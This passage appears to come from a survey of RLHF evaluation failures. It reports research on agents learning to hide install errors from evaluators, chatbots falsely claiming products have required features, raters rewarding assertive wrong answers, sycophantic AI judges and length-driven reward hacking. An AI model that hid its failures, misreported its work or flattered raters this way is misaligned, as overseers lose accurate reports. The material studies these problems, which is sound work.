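$$\big[\bar E^{+}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^{+}(\pi^{*})\big] + \big[\bar E^{-}(\pi^{*}) - \bar E^{-}(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^{*})\big] + \big[J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

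Both brackets on the right are positive because each policy is better by its own measure, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. If the bracket with $\bar E^{+}$ is positive, the policy shows deceptive inflation. If the bracket with $\bar E^{-}$ is positive, it shows overjustification.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It gives the form that a loss must take, but not how often RLHF ends in a loss or how large the loss is. Overestimation is also not always a sign of a bad policy, since Lang and colleagues construct a case in which even the best available action looks better than it is.

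The theory assumes that evaluators' beliefs about what they see stay the same during training, even as training changes how often those beliefs are right. This assumption matters a great deal. If evaluators knew exactly which policy they were rating and reasoned perfectly, the average believed return would equal the average true return. Someone who knew that this robot always hovers its hand in front of the camera would not mistake the picture for a grasp. Real evaluators may become suspicious, and we might hope that this would solve the problem.

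### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues use a small example to show how much an evaluator's suspicion can help. An AI agent installs software by typing commands, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. If it tries, it can leave error messages in the log or send them to `/dev/null`, which discards them.

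Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$. If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. Let $p_H$ be the evaluator's probability that it hid one. The table uses $r = 1$, $p_H = 0.5$ and a 50% chance that the CUDA installation succeeds.

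| What the agent does after installing the drivers | Average true return | Average believed return | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In this example of deceptive inflation, RLHF picks the policy that hides errors, although it is worth 0.5 less than the honest one. Once the agent has learned this policy, every log that mentions only the drivers comes from a hidden failure, but the evaluator still thinks there is an even chance that the agent stopped.

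The two ways of trying CUDA differ only when the installation fails. The evaluator values a visible failure at −4 and the ambiguous log at $1 - p_H(5+r)$. Hiding errors therefore pays when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards the agent for concealing it. If the evaluator objected much more strongly to hiding, with $r = 5$, the threshold would fall to 50%. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

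Suspicion above the threshold leads to the right policy here, but it can also do harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping has a true return of 1 but a believed return of −4.4. Trying the installation openly has a true and believed return of −2.5, so RLHF selects it. In this case of overjustification, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because the evaluator would mistake an honest stop for a hidden failure.

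No level of suspicion produces the right policy when the installation's chance of success is above zero but below one third. Stopping is then the best choice, but hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator, because a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one shows that CUDA is installed.

In a second example, the agent benefits from needless logging. It installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message and looks the same as stopping after Python. A verbose setting confirms success, but the evaluator dislikes the long log, which lowers the value by 1. Relative to stopping, installing NumPy is worth 5 and a failed attempt −1. Let $p_D$ be the evaluator's probability that a log with no message means NumPy is installed,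 and let the chance of success again be 50%.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True return | Believed return if $p_D = 0.1$ | Believed return if $p_D = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Tries NumPy with default logging | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distrustful evaluator gets the long log and loses 0.5. The trusting evaluator gets no NumPy and loses 2.0, because the agent receives most of the credit for an installation it never attempted. With these numbers, the switch between the two outcomes comes at $p_D = 0.3$. Default logging is the best policy, but it never scores highest at any level of trust, because its successes look like stopping and its failures are visible.

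These experiments are deliberately tiny, with only 28 pairs of distinct attempts and no language model. They show convincingly that the incentive exists, but a real evaluator with a log of several thousand lines might check some of the lines, or overlook an error in plain view.

### Why more ratings don't help

More ratings average out random slips, but they can't correct a mistake that comes from what all the evaluators are looking at. An agent that stopped and an agent that hid a failure leave the same log, so evaluators with the same beliefs will value both attempts equally, however many evaluators there are. Further ratings only make the estimate of the believed return more precise, and the theorem already assumes an unlimited number of ratings. Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness.

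Asking evaluators to choose by a different rule may not help either. Lang and colleagues describe a case with three outcomes, in which the best looks the same as a mediocre one and the third looks different. An agent that aims for the best outcome occasionally gets the third by accident, but it can always get the mediocre one. If evaluators favour the appearance that the best and mediocre outcomes share, the agent aims for the mediocre one, because that produces the favoured appearance every time. If they don't, the agent aims for the third, so no set of answers leads it to aim for the best.

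### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs can recover

If developers know what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, they could instead work backwards from the ratings, looking for returns that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce without changing the return the evaluator expects from any possible log.

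In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero because the other logs determine the rewards of enough states to work out the rewards in the two cases that look alike. When Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's beliefs into the reward learning, the agent chose default logging at both levels of trust in the table.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Developers can therefore learn from the ratings only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the true values of 10 and 10 predict the same choices by the evaluator as −90 for success with errors logged and 110 for success with errors suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress its errors, even though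 the developers had modelled the evaluator correctly. In the experiments, the corrected method still produced an agent that hid errors when the chance of success was 50%. It produced the right policy when the chance was 10%, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

Using this outside a toy example would require knowing what evaluators believe about every log they might see, and those beliefs differ from person to person. Small errors in the assumed beliefs are guaranteed to cause only small errors in the recovered return, but only where the ambiguity is zero. In a complex environment, people don't form beliefs about the whole state of the system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about. They also mention combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from evaluators who see everything, which seems more practical. Another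 of their suggestions is to let evaluators question the AI system about what it did, though getting truthful answers is itself an unsolved problem.

### Rating after the consequences are known

Sometimes the rater lacks information about the future. A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant doesn't yet know whether the product will suit them, so a rating given at that moment is partly a prediction, and the assistant can influence it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes asking for the rating after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer the bad ones would be unethical, so a language model simulates what the customer does and what happens next.

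They tested the method on chatbots that advise people about products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

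Llama-3.1-70B, a larger open language model, played the customer, supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Liang and colleagues trained one version of each chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the simulated customer learned how the purchase turned out.

Training Llama-2-7B with PPO on immediate ratings led to an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training it on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

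Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of a chatbot built on Llama-3-8B, another small open model. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement and could keep or return it. Finally, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
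|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the ratings people gave before the outcome did not correlate significantly with true utility.

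This is good evidence that real people can miss a serious failure when they give immediate ratings. It is weaker evidence that hindsight ratings work as a training method, because a language model gave the training ratings. The human study tested only the finished chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people's own hindsight ratings would train a chatbot equally well.

The simulated outcomes are another limitation. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still help, provided it doesn't read the conversation, because what the chatbot says then can't bias the prediction upward. Their results partly support this. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12. But a chatbot can influence which product the customer buys, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that a product will satisfy people, training will reward the chatbot for recommending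 it.

Hindsight also reveals only some consequences. In the human study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so their second rating couldn't reflect a suitable product they had missed. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as evaluators see further into the future, but the proof gives later outcomes progressively less weight, so late harm counts for little by assumption. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. A buyer can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effects of career advice may take years to appear and be hard to trace back to the conversation.

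## Confident answers and the factual errors raters miss

The evaluators of the robot hand could not see its depth. People who rate a chatbot's answer can see all of it and look up the facts, but they may still approve a false claim because it is worded confidently. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how often raters miss such errors.

In one study of what an overall rating captures, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave the same texts an overall mark from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall mark most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. The low weight on factual errors isn't necessarily a mistake, since some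 users may well mind a refusal more than a small factual slip, but it means a single mark can hide these errors.

As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. Raters marked it down more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in these answers, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect their judgement of everything else.

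### The same prompts in different tones

For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues added one of four preambles, hidden from the raters, to the prompts. One asked for a cautious and uncertain answer, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one. The other two asked for simple or complex language. A baseline had no preamble. Five language models wrote 1,500 answers in total, and crowdworkers marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

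A preamble can change a model's error rate as well as its tone, so the crowdworkers' marks alone couldn't show whether tone had misled them. The researchers therefore marked 300 of the answers carefully themselves and used these expert labels as the gold standard. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Preamble | Crowdworkers' estimate | Experts' estimate | Crowdworkers' estimate as a share of the experts' |
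|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowdworkers' labels ranked the assertive answers as the most accurate and the cautious ones as the least, but the expert labels reversed that order. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught fewer than one in ten of the errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half of those in cautious answers. They also missed more misrepresentations of the prompt when the answer was assertive. This is evaluation error, and no reward model was involved.

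The cautious preamble also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Crowdworkers often marked refusals as irrelevant or badly formatted, and a refusal contains few facts to get wrong. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals doesn't significantly change their conclusions. But if refusals are left out, the prompts that models still answered under the cautious preamble may have been easier. The remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The lower error rate that experts found in them is therefore poor evidence that asking a model to be cautious makes it more accurate. A better test would present the same claims in different tones.

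The expert sample was also small. The percentages correspond to about 6 faulty answers out of 48 for the cautious preamble and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finding that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive answers is somewhat firmer but still needs a larger replication. The experts were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

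If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF should produce more of it. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between overall scores and perceived assertiveness, although good answers may simply seem more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways. Apart from its effect on tone, RLHF may also make errors harder to spot.

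### Random slips and a shared bias

As with errors hidden from view, collecting more ratings averages out random slips but not raters' shared bias towards confident wording. Suppose a correct but hesitant answer is 1 point better in true reward than a wrong but assertive one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who make only random slips choose the correct answer 73% of the time. If assertive wording is worth an extra 1.5 points to every rater, the correct answer falls 0.5 points behind and each rater chooses it 38% of the time. The table gives the chance that a majority of raters choose the correct answer.

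| Number of raters | Random slips only | Random slips and a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 11 | 95% | 20% |
| 101 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

The same thing happens when raters give marks instead of choosing between answers. If $b$ is the bias they share and $\sigma$ is the typical size of each rater's own random error, the typical error of an average of $n$ independent ratings is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

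As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches $b$. A reward model fitted to enough comparisons would likewise put the correct answer 1 point ahead in the unbiased case and 0.5 points behind in the biased one.

Checking how often raters agree won't necessarily expose the bias. If assertive wording were worth 3 points instead of 1.5, two biased raters would agree 79% of the time, compared with 61% for two raters who make only random errors, so a developer who chose raters for their consistency would choose the biased group.

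Real ratings contain both independent and shared errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), paid raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict, from about 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched it 80.6% of the time. If the mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

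### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

Research on choice blindness gives reason to doubt that asking people to explain their ratings would catch the bad ones. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with chatbot replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF and explained some of their choices. For four pairs per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply, labelled as their choice. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen a reply about how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific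 and accurate.

Not everyone was deceived so completely. In 34.5% of cases, the explanation fitted the reply the participant had originally chosen; in 21% it drew on the swapped reply, and in 35.5% it was too vague to trace to either. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards.

The 91% figure doesn't measure the share of labels that are wrong, because an ordinary rating platform would have recorded each choice before any swap. The page also showed only one reply, without its original A or B label, which made the swap harder to notice. The experiment is better evidence against relying on people's explanations, since they gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. It also suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though asking people to repeat the comparison would test this more directly.

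Wu then tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the HH-RLHF training pairs. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved a small reward model's average score gap between the better and worse replies in held-out pairs. For a model about 23 times larger, the gap halved at 32.6%. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed, with the small model's falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped and by 4.5 when 30% were.

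Random errors would produce roughly this result. If 73% of raters prefer an answer and 30% of the labels are then swapped at random, 59% of the recorded choices still favour it. Its fitted lead falls from 1 point to 0.37, but the order stays the same. Accuracy depends only on the order, so it can stay high even when the gaps between the reward model's scores become much smaller.

Errors did more damage when they were concentrated on pairs with similar scores. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely on these close pairs, but his evidence for this comes from AI judges, not people.

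To see how the damage affects answers, Wu used best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With half of the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected answers no higher than random picks. The corrupted model's own score still rose as it chose from more answers.

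Wu's test pairs kept their original labels, so held-out accuracy could reveal some of the damage he had introduced, but it can't detect a bias that affects both the training and test labels.

### More time and expertise

Better-qualified raters with more time should miss fewer errors, but they still miss many. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI contractors review code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they found far fewer of the bugs than AI models did. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame short reviews, then gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

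Practice may make raters more accurate. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The researchers credit practice, but raters in the later round also spent an average of about 4.6 minutes per sentence, up from 2.4 in the first. That average includes raters who had AI assistance, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from experience and how much from working more slowly.

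Longer reviews also cost more, so a developer on a fixed budget gets fewer ratings and averages out less of the random error. Experts may care about different things from the people who will use the system.

A checklist is a cheaper way to make raters look for factual errors, but it changes what the overall mark measures. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, overall marks followed the listed errors more closely when people had checked for those errors than when they hadn't seen the list. This helps if the list covers what matters, but qualities missing from it may count for too little.

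### Critiques written by a model

Developers can have a language model point out possible flaws for people to check, rather than asking people to find every flaw themselves. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Raters who read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters without them. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. But the critiques seemed to leave out some flaws that the models could recognise when asked whether a summary had any.

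McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train a stronger critic, CriticGPT, from GPT-4. Training a critic on human ratings risks rewarding critiques that are merely convincing. To reduce this risk, they trained it mostly on code with deliberately inserted bugs, so raters could check whether a critique had found a known bug. This gives the ratings a firmer basis, but inserted bugs differ from those that language models naturally produce.

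They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so only 6% of the time. The critic helped people find problems, but the comparison overstates how much, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged.

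The critic also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false ones. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer invented ones. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new consistent biases into the ratings. They did not test whether training on assisted ratings produces a better policy.

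Rewarding critiques for their results is one way to avoid relying on raters' taste in critiques. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic according to how well another model corrected its code after reading the critique. The training needed no human supervision, and the critiques raised the share of programs that passed. This approach is promising for code, but less useful for questions whose corrected answers can't be checked automatically.

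How much assistance helps raters judge factual claims depends on its form. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. Individual raters without assistance were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

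Even the quotations stopped helping in the later round, when the raters had become more accurate. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than raters working alone. A developer would therefore have to keep testing the assistance as raters improve.

Assistance can also make raters' mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the range shrank from five points to one. Four ratings are too few to establish a general effect, and nobody knows which set was more accurate. But if a critique leads every rater to the same mistake, averaging their ratings no longer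 removes it, as the formula above shows.

### AI raters in place of people

AI raters can replace people entirely for at least some judgements. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker searched the web and produced 50 verdicts on each sentence, then took the most common one. Its confidence was the share of the 50 that agreed with that verdict. Jain and colleagues compared the fact-checker with people and with combined methods, in which people rated only the sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

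| Who rates the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people using search results and quotations for the uncertain cases | 91.3% |

The AI rater was clearly better overall, but on the 280 uncertain sentences it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Sampling 50 verdicts removes much of the random variation in a model's output, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. People helped because they made mistakes on somewhat different sentences.

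These results are good evidence for combining people and AI on factual questions, though the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The gold labels came from other human raters and were high quality, but they may contain errors. Such labels will become harder to collect as AI systems take on questions that experts struggle to judge.

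AI raters also have weaknesses that can be difficult to predict from their accuracy. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine corrected him almost every time, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When he reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This is a form of sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. The result matters most when a person discusses a verdict with the AI before accepting it, a step that automated rating doesn't need.

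Replacing human raters with AI judges may not remove the preference for confident wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether phrases expressing certainty or doubt affected AI judges when the answer's correctness stayed the same. Most of the judges were biased against such phrases, especially those expressing doubt. Newer judges may do better, but developers would need to test them for this bias. If people and AI judges both mark down honest uncertainty, combining their ratings will preserve the bias.

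## Answer length: what a reward model learns from ratings besides quality

The failures in the last two sections came from the ratings. A reward model can also mispredict what raters approve, and the best-studied case involves answer length. Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF, and earlier researchers had largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the reward gained in training came from length.

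### How much of the gain was length

The researchers trained Llama-7B, a small open language model, on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no raters, because a language model wrote the losing reply after being told, for example, to be unhelpful.

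Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. Little of the gain within a band comes from length, so adding up these gains shows how much of the total gain had other causes.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
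| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate over the initial policy: standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight initial answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because WebGPT answers from before and after standard PPO hardly overlapped in length. The run with the stronger KL penalty is a better guide because it kept the two sets closer in length, and length still accounted for about 85% of the gain. Stack's initial answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to raise the reward by making them longer.

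For the length-only test, they replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward does not depend on content, yet the policies trained on it beat the initial ones about as often as policies trained with standard PPO did.

AI judges decided these win rates and may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the initial model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53%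 of the time. The experiment is good evidence that these reward models did little besides push the policy towards longer answers, but it doesn't show that the extra text was worthless.

### The raters' share and the reward model's share

WebGPT is the only one of the three datasets that records the judgements of people hired to compare answers. They chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. When the reward model trained on their choices scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with answer length.

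If scores and lengths follow a joint bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that the reward model scores the longer of two answers higher about 76% of the time. Raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, and correcting for random slips, based on their 73% agreement rate, would raise that only to about 58%. The reward model therefore seems to have turned a mild preference for length into a strong one, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of answers.

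A developer could measure the exaggeration properly by having people and the reward model judge the same new pairs, then comparing how often each picks the longer answer at each difference in length. The gap between the two rates is reward-model error. Testing whether the raters' own preference for length is a mistake requires pairs in which an expert judges that the extra words add nothing of value. If raters still choose the longer answer, that is evaluation error. If they don't, their usual preference for length may just be a preference for fuller answers, which Singhal and colleagues accept as a legitimate thing to reward.

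In most individual training pairs, the reward model gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When it confidently favoured the answer the raters had rejected, that answer was usually the longer one. These mistakes can't reflect the raters' taste for length, because the raters had chosen the shorter answer.

### Why fitting rewards length

Suppose a reward model starts with a score of zero for everything and can only learn a weight $a$ on length, so that $r = a \times \text{length}$. Let $d_i$ be the winner's length minus the loser's in the $i$-th pair. The slope of the Bradley-Terry fit at $a = 0$ is

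$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(a\,d_i)\,\Big|_{a=0} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

If winners are longer on average, the slope is positive and fitting raises the weight on length. The same holds for bullet points, a confident tone or any other feature that winners have more of.

A weight on length can help a reward model only if the model hasn't already captured everything raters care about. A limited set of comparisons seldom teaches it that much, and length is much easier to detect than thoroughness. In Singhal and colleagues' data, the longer answer had won in most of the pairs that the reward model learned most easily.

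The comparisons also can't show whether length caused the wins. Suppose that the more thorough answer in every pair is also 50 words longer. A reward of 1 point for thoroughness then fits the comparisons as well as a reward of 0.02 points per word, but only the second reward gives an extra point for 50 words of padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of ambiguity doesn't depend on sample size, so more pairs of the same kind won't remove it. To tell the two rewards apart, a developer would need pairs such as a thorough answer and a padded one of equal length.

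### Accuracy and its ceiling

Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Singhal and colleagues' reward models were right 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Disagreement among raters limits how high this figure can go. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, a model that predicts their choices as well as possible will still be wrong about the other 30%. Let $A$ be the chance that two raters agree on a random pair, and $C$ the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Then

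$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If raters agree 73% of the time, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 84% if raters split in the same proportion on every pair, and 73% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model with 73% accuracy might therefore be at the ceiling or 11 points below it. Collecting several ratings per pair and predicting the majority choice would raise the ceiling.

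A held-out test also misses any length bias that the training and test pairs share. Always choosing the longer answer gets 55.7% accuracy on WebGPT, a lead over guessing about half as large as the reward model's.

Newer benchmarks avoid part of this problem by using answers that are known to be right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The table gives the results of the best model the paper lists, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 84.1.

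| Domain | What the reward model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Prefer the answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Prefer the answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Prefer the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | Prefer the right choice between refusing and complying | 96.7 |
| Focus | Prefer the answer that stays on topic | 98.4 |
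| Ties | Put all valid answers above all invalid ones, without strong favourites | 81.2 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which left more room for differences between their scores.

These scores compare the learned reward with a gold label, not with the raters, so a reward model that copied the raters' mistakes would lose points. The gold labels can also be wrong. Those for factuality come from two language models that had to agree, so an error they share would count as the truth. For surface features, the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) points to RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and whether differences in style affect their scores.

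### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts results depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers to each prompt. The average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on tests such as mathematics and coding.

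With PPO, the link between benchmark score and results was much weaker. Of the 17 reward models used to train policies, all those that suited the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. An earlier comparison, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), even found that among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF.

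Training the policy depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score doesn't change how accurately the reward model predicts which answer raters prefer, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving the KL penalty.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, make a more basic objection to accuracy, which is that it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. They analyse policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. These methods adjust each answer's logit, the internal number that sets its probability. In the simplest version of their model, where training on one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones, the logit of answer $y$ changes at the rate

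$$\pi(y)\,\big[\hat r(y) - V\big]$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average learned reward. Answers that score above average gain, and they gain faster if the policy already writes them often.

Some errors are therefore harmless. If an answer scores below the policy's initial average, training makes it less likely, and a small error in its score usually makes no difference. An error on an answthat the policy almost never writes also has little effect, at least over a limited amount of training.

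An error in the reward model is harmful if it gives a bad answer the top score, which is ordinary reward hacking. An error that gives a bad answer a middling score can also do harm. If the policy writes that answer often and it scores above average, training will make that answer more likely for a while and take longer to reach the best one.

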